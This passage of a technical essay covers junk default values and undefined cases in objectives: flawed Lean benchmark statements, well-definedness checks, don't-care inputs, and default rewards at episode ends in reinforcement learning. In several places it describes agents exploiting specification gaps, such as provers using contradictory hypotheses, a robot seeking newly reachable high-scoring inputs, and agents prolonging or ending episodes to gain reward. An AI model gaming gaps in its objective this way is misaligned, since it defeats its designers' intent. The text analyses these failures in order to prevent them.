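The best measurements of how default values affect a goal come from theorem proving. In a typical benchmark, someone translates an ordinary mathematics problem into a formal statement in Lean, and an AI system, called a prover, tries to write a proof. Lean's kernel, a small program that checks every step, accepts or rejects the proof. The formal statement acts as the prover's goal predicate, since the prover succeeds when the kernel accepts a proof of it. The kernel has no access to the original problem, so it can't detect a bad translation.

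Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, collected examples of bad translations. One comes from the benchmark FormalMath and concerns two sets of numbers. M contains every number of the form a² + 1, and N contains every number of the form b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. The problem is to show that everything in M is also in N, but not the reverse. This is true because b² − 4b + 5 = (b − 2)² + 1. The Lean translation used natural numbers, for which b² − 4b is 0 when b is 1, 2 or 3:

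| b | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b² − 4b + 5 in ordinary arithmetic | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| b² − 4b + 5 with Lean's natural numbers | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 17 |

The number 2 is in M because 1² + 1 = 2, but truncation removes it from N. The formal statement is therefore false, so no prover can solve the problem.

To find such cases in bulk, Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs that scan formal statements for risky operations. For example, when a program finds a/b, it tries to prove b ≠ 0 from the problem's hypotheses and issues a warning if it fails. A condition like b ≠ 0, which ensures that an expression has a proper value, is called a guard. They ran these checks on 13 released versions of five benchmarks, with 10,318 problems in total. Many problems appear in several versions, so the totals count them more than once.

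The checks produced 4,833 warnings. The largest group, 1,518, were about possible division by zero. Another 796 were about subtraction of natural numbers, 540 about functions such as square roots and logarithms outside their usual range, and 538 about integer division, which rounds.

A warning doesn't prove that a statement is wrong. The program may have missed a guard, for instance when a variable's type already rules out 0. Ammanamanchi and colleagues checked 55 warnings from one benchmark by hand and found no guard in 42 cases. The other 13 were false alarms.

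For 398 of the findings, the software produced a certificate of an error, such as specific numbers that make the statement false. Many of these problems are unrelated to junk values. In 199 cases, the benchmark file contained an axiom, which lets a prover cite the assumed fact instead of proving it.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues took 20 statements with certified defects, corrected them by hand, and gave both versions to two provers. Neither prover solved any of the originals, which were unprovable. After correction, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved 3 and Kimina-Prover-8B solved 2, so defects in the benchmark caused some of the failures on the original statements. The sample is small, and the experiment doesn't measure the effect of junk values alone because the defects were of several kinds. Unprovable statements also limit the maximum score. A perfect prover would get only 90% on a benchmark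 in which a tenth of the statements are false.

Defects can also inflate scores by making a statement easier than the original problem. For example, no number x satisfies 1/x = 0 in ordinary mathematics, but in Lean x = 0 does. If a benchmark asked for such an x as one step of a harder problem, a prover could complete that step just by giving x = 0. ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate problems, contains statements that are weaker than the originals for various reasons. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues compared it with a human-corrected version, the provers they tested solved fewer problems in the corrected version. A benchmark can contain both impossible and overly easy statements, and their effects on the score may partly cancel out.

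A prover can similarly exploit an accidental contradiction, even without a junk value. One problem in the benchmark CombiBench concerned an infinite repeating word whose shortest period is N. The translator expressed "shortest" by requiring that no number smaller than N be a period. But 0 is smaller than N, and shifting a word by 0 places leaves it unchanged, so 0 counts as a period in Lean. The hypotheses therefore contradict each other, and any conclusion follows from them. Ammanamanchi and colleagues print a model-generated proof that only derives the contradiction, without any reasoning about words. The correct translation considers only periods greater than 0.

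### A lemma that lost its infinite cases

Some junk values leave a statement true and provable but reduce what it covers. In *Formalizing inverse problems in the age of AI*, Clason, Helin and colleagues (2026) found one in a lemma from AutoIP, a Lean library whose code AI agents wrote. The lemma is about Hilbert spaces, which have lengths and right angles and may have infinitely many dimensions. If U and V are subspaces, U is finite-dimensional, and dim U < dim V, then V contains a nonzero vector at right angles to everything in U.

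If U is a line and V is a plane in ordinary space, for example, some direction in the plane is perpendicular to the line. In general, a vector must satisfy dim U conditions to be perpendicular to U. V has more than dim U independent directions, so it contains a nonzero vector that satisfies them all. The argument also works if V has infinitely many dimensions.

The agents wrote the hypothesis with Mathlib's function finrank, which gives the dimension of a space as a natural number. No natural number is the dimension of an infinite-dimensional space, so Mathlib returns the junk value 0:

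| U | V | dim U < dim V | finrank U < finrank V |
|---|---|---|---|
| a line | a plane | true | 1 < 2, true |
| a plane | a line | false | 2 < 1, false |
| a line | infinite-dimensional | true | 1 < 0, false |

When V is infinite-dimensional, the formal hypothesis is false whatever U is, so the formal lemma doesn't apply. The kernel correctly accepted the proof, because the formal lemma is true, but this lemma is weaker than the one Clason and colleagues wrote.

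If U weren't required to be finite-dimensional, the same junk value would make the lemma false. Let U be an entire infinite-dimensional space and V a line in it. Then finrank U is 0 and finrank V is 1, so the hypothesis holds, but no nonzero vector is orthogonal to the whole space. A default that makes a hypothesis false weakens the theorem, whereas one that makes a hypothesis true can make the theorem itself false. The  second problem is easier to notice because attempts to prove the theorem fail.

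Clason and colleagues systematically tested for bad hypotheses. For every statement in the library, a program generated one task to find a case in which the hypotheses hold and another to find a case in which they fail. AI agents had to complete both, which rules out hypotheses that are contradictory or always true. These tests exposed a well-known textbook theorem whose hypothesis is so strong that, for some of the methods to which textbooks apply it, it holds only in degenerate cases. But the tests would have missed the dimension lemma, because a line and a plane, in that order, satisfy its hypothesis, and the same pair in reverse order violates it.

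Comparing the formal and informal hypotheses one by one, as the mathematician Scott Armstrong has his agents do, wouldn't have helped either, because the informal lemma requires dim U < dim V and the formal one has a matching inequality. Only a reader who knows what finrank returns for an infinite-dimensional space would see the difference. Clason and colleagues repaired the lemma by comparing dimensions as cardinal numbers, which include infinite sizes and so need no junk value here.

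### Repairs in Formal Conjectures

Larger counts of mistranslations come from Formal Conjectures, a public collection of research problems in Lean that Google DeepMind maintains. Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Conjectures*, report that contributors have fixed 291 "misformalizations", meaning formal statements that don't match the intended mathematics. They sort them by cause:

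| Cause | Number fixed |
|---|---|
| Misrepresenting the source, such as omitting a hypothesis | 140 |
| Overlooking how Lean represents types or operations | 103 |
| Missing a convention that the source leaves implicit | 23 |
| Errors that crept in as other publications repeated a problem | 15 |
| Misreading Lean's syntax, such as misplaced brackets | 9 |
| A mathematical mistake in the source | 1 |

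The 103 errors about types and operations include some caused by junk values, such as truncated subtraction, and others that involve no default. For example, one contributor used Lean's predefined notion of a partition for a problem about dividing up a group. That notion combines subgroups into the smallest subgroup containing them all, but the problem was about their plain union. The most common cause, misrepresenting the source, could arise in any formal language.

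Another error in this group resembles one caused by a junk value, although the value involved is standard mathematics. A contributor tried to define polynomials whose coefficients are all odd by requiring the coefficient of xⁱ to be odd for every natural number i. The polynomial 3x + 1 should qualify, but its coefficients of x² and all higher powers are 0, which is even. No polynomial could satisfy the condition until someone restricted it to powers up to the polynomial's degree.

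The value of an expression can also depend on the type of its numbers. In Lean, (1/2) · 2 is 1 for rational numbers but 0 for natural numbers, because natural-number division rounds 1/2 down to 0. If a benchmark asked for the value of this expression without fixing the type, a solver could prove either answer. Formal Conjectures prevents this by declaring the answer's type in advance.

Counts of repairs to Formal Conjectures vary by source. In *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) count 511 fixes as of October 2, 2026, among 3,604 statements. Firsching and colleagues count 7,559 statements, including more than 2,700 that mainly test or support definitions. A count of fixes is not an error rate, because it leaves out mistakes that nobody has found yet.

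Audits of fixed samples give a better idea of how common such errors are. Firsching and colleagues examined 100 statements from an early release and found 14 that didn't match their sources. Four of these were unprovable, three were weaker than intended, and the other seven differed slightly in meaning but were still valid problems and at least as hard. Browning and colleagues translated 50 theorems by hand over ten months and reviewed each one. AI systems then found mistakes in 11 of the translations, so expert care evidently doesn't eliminate these errors, whatever their cause.

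### The case for junk values

Despite these risks, Lean's users still prefer junk values because they make expressions easier to rewrite. Meiburg and colleagues explain that earlier versions of Lean avoided junk values by making division take three inputs: a numerator, a denominator, and a proof that the denominator wasn't 0. If a mathematician showed that a + b = c and replaced a + b with c in 1/(a + b), the accompanying proof still showed that a + b ≠ 0, not that c ≠ 0, and the mathematician had to repair it before going on. With junk values, division takes only the two numbers, so there is no proof to repair.

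The value 0 also lets some laws hold without conditions. For example, (a + b)/c = a/c + b/c is true even when c is 0, because both sides are then 0. If 0/0 were 1, the law would fail when all three numbers are 0, since the left side would be 1 and the right side 2. Someone proving a theorem can use such a law without first checking that c isn't 0, which makes the proof shorter. These are good reasons for a mathematical library to choose 0, but they don't help decide how to value an idle day at a depot.

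Meiburg and colleagues also argue that junk values are less dangerous than they look, because they can change a theorem's meaning only if they affect its statement or the definitions it uses. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, uses only addition, powers and inequality, so the junk values of the many divisions and integrals in its proof can't change what the theorem means. This argument doesn't apply to an agent's objective, because the agent optimises the value of the whole formula, and every division in it can affect what the agent does.

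Meiburg and colleagues' own theorem was less well protected against a bad default value. It uses relative entropy, which measures how easily experiments can distinguish one quantum state, ρ, from another, σ. Textbooks define it as infinite when ρ can produce a result that σ never produces, because a single such result rules out σ. They could have followed Mathlib's conventions and used 0 instead, which would have kept every value an ordinary real number.

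But the theorem takes the minimum relative entropy over a set of states σ, and relative entropy is never negative. With a default of 0, the states easiest to tell apart from ρ would have attained the minimum. Meiburg and colleagues therefore kept infinity as a possible value, though this made the arithmetic more awkward. This choice helped them find a step in the published proof that subtracted quantities that might both be infinite.

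Avoiding junk values makes proofs longer, but this matters less when people don't write the proofs. AI agents wrote all of AutoIP's Lean code, about 22,000 lines excluding tests. Clason and colleagues estimate that one premium AI subscription for three months would have been enough to produce it. They think the extra length matters little, so the library is meant to define each function only where it has a proper value. Its theorems also include hypotheses that exclude Mathlib's junk values.

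For example, the agents changed the Moore–Penrose inverse, which recovers an unknown quantity x from measured data y by finding the smallest x that fits the data best. For some data in infinite-dimensional problems, no best fit exists. The agents' first version returned 0 for such data, but 0 is also the correct answer for some other data. Every theorem about the inverse then had to assume that y was in the inverse's domain. The new version is a partial function with its domain built in. The change took several hours of computing because so much other code depended on the function.

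*Some Junk Theorems in Lean* collects strange but provable statements. One, which follows from the division convention, is that the Riemann zeta function has a value at 1, where textbooks leave it undefined. Removing a junk value doesn't always remove the oddity. In another example, a version of subtraction returns "no value" for 2 − 3, but Lean represents "no value" and infinity by the same object, so one can prove that 2 − 3 is infinity.

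When proofs are easy to produce, people also have more statements to read. To understand a statement that contains junk values, a reviewer has to know what every function in it returns outside its usual domain. By the time Clason and colleagues described their library, AI agents had checked every statement against the informal text, but the human authors had reviewed only 25 of the 51 theorems that the library states in Lean. An agent reviewer had also accepted the first version of the Moore–Penrose inverse.

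## Guards and don't-care cases

A designer can use the guard d ≥ 1 to stop the program from computing a score on an idle day, instead of giving that day a default score. The designer can also leave the score unspecified on purpose, as circuit designers do for inputs that don't matter.

### Computing a definedness condition

The guard for a single division is obvious, and software can work out the guard for a longer formula from its parts. Event-B is a mathematical language for modelling systems, and the *Rodin Handbook*, the manual for a tool that checks Event-B models, defines a well-definedness condition as the condition under which an expression can be safely evaluated. Let WD(A) stand for this condition. The main rules, from Métayer and Voisin (2007), in *The Event-B Mathematical Language*, are:

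| Expression | Condition for it to have a value |
|---|---|
| a number or a variable | none |
| a + b, or a comparison such as a = b | WD(a) and WD(b) |
| a/b | WD(a), WD(b) and b ≠ 0 |
| the smallest member of S | WD(S), and S is not empty and has a lower bound |
| not A | WD(A) |
| A and B | WD(A), and WD(B) if A is true |
| if A then B | WD(A), and WD(B) if A is true |
| A or B | WD(A), and WD(B) if A is false |
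| for every x, A | WD(A) for every x |

In the rule "if d ≠ 0, then u/d ≥ 0.9", the "if" part always has a truth value because it contains only a variable and a number. The "then" part has a truth value only when d ≠ 0, but it needs one only where the "if" part is true. The condition for the whole rule to have a truth value is therefore "if d ≠ 0, then d ≠ 0", which always holds.

The formula "d ≠ 0 and u/d ≥ 0.9" has the same guard, so it also always has a truth value. But on an idle day, when d = 0, it is false, whereas the "if" version is vacuously true. The designer's choice between "if" and "and" therefore determines the verdict on idle days.

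A formula can pass a well-definedness check and still be false. The Event-B wiki's *Improved WD Lemma Generation* gives the example "if y = 1 and x/y = 2, then x/y = 3". Its well-definedness condition reduces to "if y = 1, then y ≠ 0", which is easy to prove, but the formula is false when x is 2 and y is 1.

Unlike strong Kleene logic, these rules depend on the order of the parts. "d = 0 or u/d ≥ 0.9" passes, but "u/d ≥ 0.9 or d = 0" fails, because the rule for "or" requires the left side to have a value on every day. An older procedure follows Kleene's tables exactly, but its conditions grow exponentially with the length of the formula. *Efficient Well-Definedness Checking* reports that, in a test of this procedure, the program ran out of memory on formulas with more than 17 clauses.

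Their replacement computes two conditions for each formula A. T(A) holds when A has a value and is true, and F(A) holds when A has a value and is false. For "A or B", T is "T(A) or T(B)" and F is "F(A) and F(B)". The formula has a truth value exactly when T or F holds. For "u/d ≥ 0.9 or d = 0", this gives:

- T: (d ≠ 0 and u/d ≥ 0.9) or d = 0;
- F: (d ≠ 0 and u/d < 0.9) and d ≠ 0.

On an idle day T holds because d = 0, and on any other day either T or F holds, so the formula passes in this order too. The conditions grow only in proportion to the formula's size. On one of the longest test formulas, the prover Z3 took 10.5 seconds with the new procedure and 23.5 with the old one. However, Darvas and colleagues cite a survey by Chalin, who found the order-sensitive rules closer to what programmers expect.

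### When the guard fails

Programmers often attach a guard to a whole procedure as a **precondition**, which must hold when the procedure starts. A **postcondition** describes the result. *Protective Interface Specifications* (Leavens and Wing, 1998) begins with a faulty example whose precondition is "x is not too big" and whose postcondition is "result is the factorial of x". If x is −3, the precondition holds, but the factorial of −3 doesn't exist, so it is unclear what a correct program should return. Adding "x is nonnegative" to the precondition fixes the problem.

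In their terminology, the new precondition protects the postcondition. A specification is protective if its precondition always has a truth value, and its postcondition has one whenever the precondition is true. One part of a precondition may also protect another. For the parcel score, a designer could write "d ≥ 1 and 0 ≤ u/d ≤ 1" as the precondition and "result = u/d" as the postcondition. If d is 0, the first part is false, so the whole precondition is false even though u/d is undefined.

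A protective specification places no requirement on the program when the precondition is false. Meyer (1992), in *Applying "Design by Contract"*, compares this to a contract with a Paris courier. A customer who pays 100 francs to send a package of at most 5 kg is entitled to delivery within four hours, but the courier owes nothing to a customer with a heavier package. Likewise, a scoring procedure with the precondition d ≥ 1 could return 0 or a million on an idle day, or never halt, and still meet its specification.

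Meyer treats a violated precondition as a bug in the code that called the procedure. Verification tools can find such bugs in advance. OpenJML, for example, reports an error if a program might look up an array entry that doesn't exist. For the parcel score, the caller is the program that trains the robot, and d depends on what the robot does. A programmer can prevent the bug by testing for d = 0 before the call, but still has to decide, in the calling code, what happens on an idle day.

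### Don't-care cases in circuit design

Sometimes the specifier has no reason to choose a particular output for an input. A digital clock may store each decimal digit as four bits, so that 0110 means 6. Four bits have sixteen combinations, and the six from 1010 to 1111 don't encode any digit. The designer of a circuit that reads these bits will accept any output for those six, so they are **don't-care cases**.

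Consider the circuit for the lower-left bar of the display, which is lit for 0, 2, 6 and 8. The bar is dark for every odd digit, so the designer can keep it dark whenever the last bit, a, is 1. That covers three of the six unused inputs. The table shows the inputs that end in 0:

| dcba | Digit | Required output | Output of the simplest circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0000 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0010 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
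| 0100 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0110 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 1000 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 1010 | none | either | 1 |
| 1100 | none | either | 0 |
| 1110 | none | either | 1 |

The last column follows the rule "a = 0, and b = 1 or c = 0", which doesn't use bit d. If the designer had required the bar to be dark for all six unused inputs, the rule would have been "a = 0, and either b = 1 and d = 0, or b = 0 and c = 0", which needs more components.

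A circuit designer chooses outputs for don't-care inputs to save components, and the circuit does not act to make any particular input occur. But if an agent's designer assigns a value to an input on which the objective was undefined, the agent may act to bring that input about.

### The set of total extensions

We can describe a partial objective without choosing values for its undefined inputs by considering all its total extensions at once. The parcel score has one extension for each permitted idle-day score c. If c must lie between 0 and 1, one extension gives idle days 0, another gives them 0.37, and so on.

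An agent with a set of objectives instead of one needs a rule for choosing between options. Suppose it can take a safe option worth 5 or an open option whose value v the designer has specified only as between 0 and 10.

The agent can pick any total extension and maximise it. If it picks v = 3, it takes the safe option, and if it picks v = 7, it takes the open one. Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, defends a rule of this kind for people facing indeterminate outcomes. He argues that they must resolve the indeterminacy capriciously, but that each choice constrains their later ones.

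Without that constraint, an agent could pay for swaps that gain it nothing. Suppose it holds the safe option, picks v = 8, and pays 1 to swap for the open option. If it then picks v = 2, it pays another 1 to swap back, so it holds the safe option again but has lost 2. An agent that keeps its first pick avoids this loss, though its behavior still depends on an arbitrary number.

**Supervaluation** accepts only what holds under every extension. Some free logicians apply it to sentences about nonexistent things. The safe option is better when v is below 5 and the open option is better when v is above 5, so the rule doesn't rank either above the other. It can still reject an option worth 4, which is worse than the safe option whatever v is.

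More generally, an agent can keep only the policies that are optimal for at least one reward function in the set. *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (2012) gives an efficient way to find these policies. Here both the safe option and the open option remain, so the agent still has to choose between them. Philosophers face the same difficulty when it is indeterminate whether an act is permissible. Bales (2017) notes that it is unclear when such an act is worth choosing, and gives a counterexample to two existing answers.

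One rule is to rank options by their worst possible value. The safe option's worst value is 5 and the open option's is 0, so the agent takes the safe one. This rule always gives a ranking if the set of possible values has a lower limit, and it can score a history that stops before its outcome is known. But it ignores everything except the lower limit, so an option worth anywhere from 4.9 to 1,000 loses to one worth 5.

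An agent that ranks options by their worst value can even select an option that no extension ranks first. Suppose one option is worth v, another is worth 10 − v, and a third is worth 4, where v can be anything from 0 to 10 depending on the extension. The first two options each have a worst value of 0, so the agent takes the third. But under every extension, at least one of the first two is worth 5 or more.

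A variant uses regret, the gap between an option's value and the best value available under the same extension. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) applies it to partly specified reward functions and chooses the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest. The safe option's largest regret is 10 − 5 = 5, when v is 10, and the open option's is 5 − 0 = 5, when v is 0. An agent that flips a coin between them has an expected value of 2.5 + 0.5v and a largest regret of 2.5. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) applies the same criterion but considers only deterministic policies, which excludes the coin flip.

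The three main rules differ less when the designer narrows the range:

| Range of v | Pick any one | Every extension | Worst value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | depends on the pick | no verdict | safe |
| 6 to 10 | open | open | open |
| 0 to 4 | safe | safe | safe |

### When a gap is harmless

A don't-care case can't affect what a perfect optimiser does if either of two conditions holds:

- **Unreachability:** no policy under consideration has any chance of reaching the input.
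- **Same best policy:** one policy is the only best one under every total extension.

To see why unreachability is enough, write the expected score of a policy π under a total extension U as

Σ P(x | π) · U(x),

where the sum runs over all inputs x and P(x | π) is the probability that π leads to x. The extensions differ only at the undefined inputs. If every policy gives those inputs probability 0, they contribute nothing to the sum, and every policy has the same expected score under every extension.

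The second condition works even if the agent often reaches the gap. Suppose there is a 5% chance that snow closes every road before the first delivery. On other days the mountain route scores 0.9 and the valley route 0.88. If a snowed-in day scores c, the expected scores are:

- mountain: 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05c = 0.855 + 0.05c;
- valley: 0.95 × 0.88 + 0.05c = 0.836 + 0.05c.

The mountain route is better by 0.019 whatever c is. If the robot can also stay in the depot, which always scores c, the condition fails because staying is best when c is 1.

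If the open option's value v can be anything from 0 to 5, the safe option is among the best under every extension, but it isn't the only best option when v is 5. The two then tie, and an agent could take the open one, depending on how it breaks ties.

Leavens and Wing's method could be adapted to prove that the best policy doesn't depend on the missing value. In one of their examples, the axioms restrict a constant, bufSize, only to the range from 1 to 1,024, so "bufSize < 4096" is true whichever value it has. To test in general whether an answer is the same for every permitted value, they make a second copy of the axioms with every function renamed, then prove that both copies give the same answer. A designer could take two permitted idle-day scores, c and c′, and try to prove that the same policy is best under both.

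Unreachability is the stronger guarantee because it preserves the ranking of all policies, not just the best one. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that training often fails to find the best policy, so it may be wise to preserve the entire ranking. Suppose c may be anything from 0 to 0.5 and a skilled robot can score 0.9. Making deliveries is then best under every extension. But a half-trained robot that breaks most of its parcels might score only 0.3. If c is 0.5, that robot does better by staying in the depot, and it may never get the practice it needs to reach 0.9.

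### Inputs that become reachable

Whether an input is reachable depends on the agent and its surroundings as well as the objective. A designer who relies on an input being unreachable is predicting what the agent will be able to do, and that prediction may become false even if the objective stays the same.

Skalse and colleagues show how little it takes. Their subject is rewards that a program infers from data, which may leave some values unidentified, but the arithmetic is the same for values that a designer leaves open. Suppose a lift in a simulator always takes the robot to the first floor, where it earns 1. The roof is unreachable, so its reward r can be any number. In the real building, the lift goes to the roof 1% of the time. The expected reward for pressing the button is now

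0.99 × 1 + 0.01r,

which is 10 if r happens to be 901. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version. Even if two reward functions give every action the same expected reward in the first environment, they may differ by any amount in the second for each action whose possible results have different probabilities there. Restricting r to a range limits the damage from accidents like this one. If r can't exceed 1, the lift earns at most 1.

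The restriction helps less when the agent gains an ability that lets it seek out the input instead of reaching it 1% of the time. Suppose a designer doesn't define a score for parcels on a high shelf because the robot can't reach the shelf, and the simplest code gives those parcels the maximum score. If the robot later learns to stand on a crate, it will score higher by moving parcels to the shelf than by delivering them.

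More abilities also give the agent more arbitrary values to choose from. Suppose the best intended plan is worth 9, and each don't-care input has a value drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 10. One newly reachable input then has a 10% chance of beating the intended plan. With ten such inputs, the chance that at least one beats it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, and with fifty it is over 99%. An optimiser looks for inputs that beat the plan, and the designer can't list them in advance if they depend on abilities the designer did not foresee.

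Circuit designers have a milder version of this problem. A circuit may enter a supposedly impossible state when it is switched on or when a cosmic ray flips a bit, and some circuits get stuck there. Careful designers therefore make the circuit raise an alarm or return to normal operation in such states, rather than treating them as don't-care cases. Similarly, a designer can have a robot keep checking the guard while it runs, and stop and call a supervisor if it reaches an input outside the objective's domain.

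### "Any value will do" and "nobody considered this"

A designer who leaves the value for an input open may have decided that any value is acceptable, or may never have thought about that input. The specification can be the same either way. The depot's score doesn't depend on the color of the tape on a parcel, and the manager would agree that it shouldn't. The score also doesn't depend on whether the customer kept the contents and returned only the box, but that is only because nobody imagined it happening. Leavens and Wing note that logics in which every function is total can't distinguish a function left open on an input to give programmers freedom from one left open because it has no proper value there.

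Ignoring a case may not even leave it open. Leavens and Wing give this definition for whole numbers:

zero(k) = 0 if k = 0, and the smaller of k and zero(k − 1) otherwise.

For k = 2, the definition gives the smaller of 2 and zero(1), which is 0, and it gives 0 for every other positive number too. The equation also applies to negative numbers, even if the specifier thinks they don't matter. It makes zero(−1) at most zero(−2), which is at most −2 and at most zero(−3), and so on, so zero(−1) must be at most every negative number. No integer is that small, so the definition contradicts itself. To leave negative inputs open, the specifier has to restrict the second case to k > 0.

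Larch, the specification language that Leavens and Wing use, lets people record such decisions. Its "exempting" clause lists the expressions that the specifier has deliberately left open, such as the first item of an empty list. If a reviewer finds an open expression that the clause doesn't list, someone probably overlooked it. The clause can't include situations that the language has no words for, such as the returned box.

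An entry on the list may also be a mistake, because people may say they don't care about a value without considering what an optimiser would do with it. Before marking an idle day's score as a don't-care case, a depot manager could imagine that the score is 1 and so the robot never leaves the depot. If the manager would object to that, the score is not a don't-care case.

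## Default rewards for episodes that end, fail or cannot be scored

A reinforcement-learning program needs a numerical reward at every step of training. Sometimes the reward rule doesn't supply one, because the episode is over, the agent chose an impossible action, or the grader can't read the answer. The code then fills in a number, usually zero. Like the score of an idle day, even a default of zero acts as a threshold, separating outcomes that are better than the default from those that are worse.

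### Zero after the end

Reinforcement-learning agents usually maximise the return, which is the sum of all their future rewards. With r₁ for the first step's reward, and a discount factor γ of at most 1 that makes later rewards count for less, the return is

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

The sum of rewards has infinitely many terms, but an episode that ends after T steps provides only T of them. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes the standard way to fill in the rest. The final state is treated as an **absorbing state**, which leads only back to itself and gives a reward of 0 each time.

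Because of this convention, adding a constant c to the reward for every step can change what the agent does. Over T steps, the constant adds

c + γc + … + γᵀ⁻¹c = c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ),

or simply cT if there is no discounting. A positive c therefore favors long episodes and a negative c favors short ones. If the designer also added c to the steps after the end, then with γ below 1 every episode would gain the same c/(1 − γ), and the agent's preferences wouldn't change. The whole effect comes from leaving the reward after the end at zero.

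For example, a robot can leave a building in 10 steps, or circle the lobby first and leave after 100. Without discounting, its returns are:

| Reward per step | Leaves after 10 steps | Leaves after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −10 | −100 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| +1 | 10 | 100 |

With a reward of −1 per step, the robot leaves at once, and with +1 it keeps circling. Designers choose −1 to make an agent hurry and +1 to keep a walking robot upright.

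A reward of −1 per step can also make a bad ending attractive. If the robot can end the episode by falling down the stairs at step 3, the fall scores −3, while reaching the exit scores −10. The robot does better by falling unless reaching the exit earns a bonus of more than 7. Continuing is worthwhile only if the remaining rewards add up to more than 0. The same comparison determines whether a universal agent, an idealised agent that considers every computable environment, would avoid its own death if death gave a reward of 0 forever.

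*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) points out that adding a constant to the reward at every step makes no difference if every possible episode has the same length. When lengths vary, the constant can matter, but a program can't learn it from people's choices between pairs of equally long clips of behavior, because it raises both clips' totals by the same amount. The learned reward function still includes some constant, which may determine whether the agent tries to finish its task or to avoid finishing.

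*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes fixing this problem by including absorbing states with zero reward in the training data, which gives the learned numbers a fixed reference point. It also suggests that the problem may partly explain why researchers so often make every task a fixed length.

### An accidental survival bonus

Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, found the same effect in imitation learning, where an agent learns from recordings of an expert. In the adversarial version of this method, a network called the discriminator estimates the probability D that a step came from the expert rather than the agent. The reward is then computed from D, commonly as −log(1 − D), which is never negative, or log D, which is never positive. In both cases the reward after an episode ended was 0, often because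 nobody had thought about it, so the first formula encouraged agents to prolong episodes and the second encouraged them to end episodes early.

A small example from Kostrikov and colleagues shows how the first formula goes wrong. The expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. A rival policy moves from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again, and only then to the goal. The best possible discriminator gives these rewards, using logarithms to base 10:

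| Step | D | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 1/2 | 0.301 |
| 2 to 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 to goal | 2/3 | 0.477 |

The discriminator correctly gives the backward step zero reward, because the expert never takes it. But the backward step lets the agent go from 1 to 2 again and collect that reward twice. With γ = 0.99, the expert's return is 0.301 + 0.99 × 0.477 = 0.77 and the detour's return is 1.06, so an agent that maximises this reward won't copy the expert.

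On other tasks the bias helps, which can make a method look better than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues tested an untrained discriminator on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends if it falls. The discriminator returned D = 0.5 for everything, so every step earned the same positive reward. The agent had no information about the expert, but it scored about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's score, and did better than an agent that directly copied the expert's recorded actions. The same reward formula failed when the task was to move a robot arm to a block as quickly as possible, even with a trained discriminator and 600 human demonstrations.

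A formula that allows both positive and negative rewards doesn't fully solve the problem. Early in training, the discriminator can easily distinguish the agent from the expert, so most rewards are negative and the agent learns to end the episode early. Kostrikov and colleagues instead had the discriminator learn a reward for the absorbing state. They added that state, with a marker to identify it, to the recordings of both the expert and the agent, so the reward for having finished depended on whether the expert would have finished too. With this change, the robot arm quickly learned the task.

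### Time limits

An episode may also stop because the programmer set a time limit. Time limits give an agent more varied experience, since each new episode can start somewhere else. But a robot that is hopping steadily when time runs out would have kept earning rewards. Its future return has a true value, which nobody observed but the code can estimate.

Many learning algorithms already keep such an estimate, v(s), for the return from each state s. After a step that pays r and leads to state s′, they move the estimate for the previous state toward a target:

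- r, if s′ is a true ending;
- r + γv(s′), otherwise.

Programmers call the second case **bootstrapping** because it uses one estimate to improve another. If a robot earns 1 per step forever and γ is 0.99, its return is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Bootstrapping at the time limit gives the correct target, 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. If the code treats the time limit as a true ending, the target is 1. Because the robot's last position looks like many earlier ones, the algorithm then receives contradictory targets for the same state and learns a value between them.

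*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) compared three agents on a small grid. Reaching one corner gave a reward of 50, reaching the opposite corner gave 20, each move gave −1, staying put gave 0, and every episode stopped after three steps. The first agent used the standard code, which treats the time limit as a true ending, and had no information about the time left. It always headed for the nearest goal, even when it couldn't arrive in time. The second agent also received the remaining time as an input, and learned to stay put when both goals were too far away. The third bootstrapped at the limit and headed for the more rewarding goal, which is the best policy if there is no limit.

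The second and third agents suit different tasks. If the time limit is part of the task, the agent should know how much time is left. On Hopper, an agent given this information learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out, which gained distance but would have ended in a fall. If the limit is only a convenience for training, the code should bootstrap when the limit is reached. An agent trained this way on episodes of 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

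Gym, a standard interface between agents and simulated tasks, made it easy to mistake an interruption for a true ending because it reported both with a single flag, "done". According to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, most users treated every "done" as a true ending. In July 2022, only one of the first four tutorials that Google returned for a popular algorithm handled the difference correctly. Version 0.26 of Gym and its successor, Gymnasium, therefore return two flags, "terminated" for true endings and "truncated" for interruptions. The developers rejected designs that would have let old code keep running, because that code would have kept the error.

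The Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* describes the current practice, which is to bootstrap after a truncation but not after a termination. It also counts a robot leaving its permitted area as a truncation. Bootstrapping is less reliable in that case because no episode continues beyond the boundary, so later experience cannot correct the value estimates for states outside it. When an episode is truncated by a time limit, the estimate for its last state can be corrected later, since that state may occur in the middle of another episode.

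### Impossible actions

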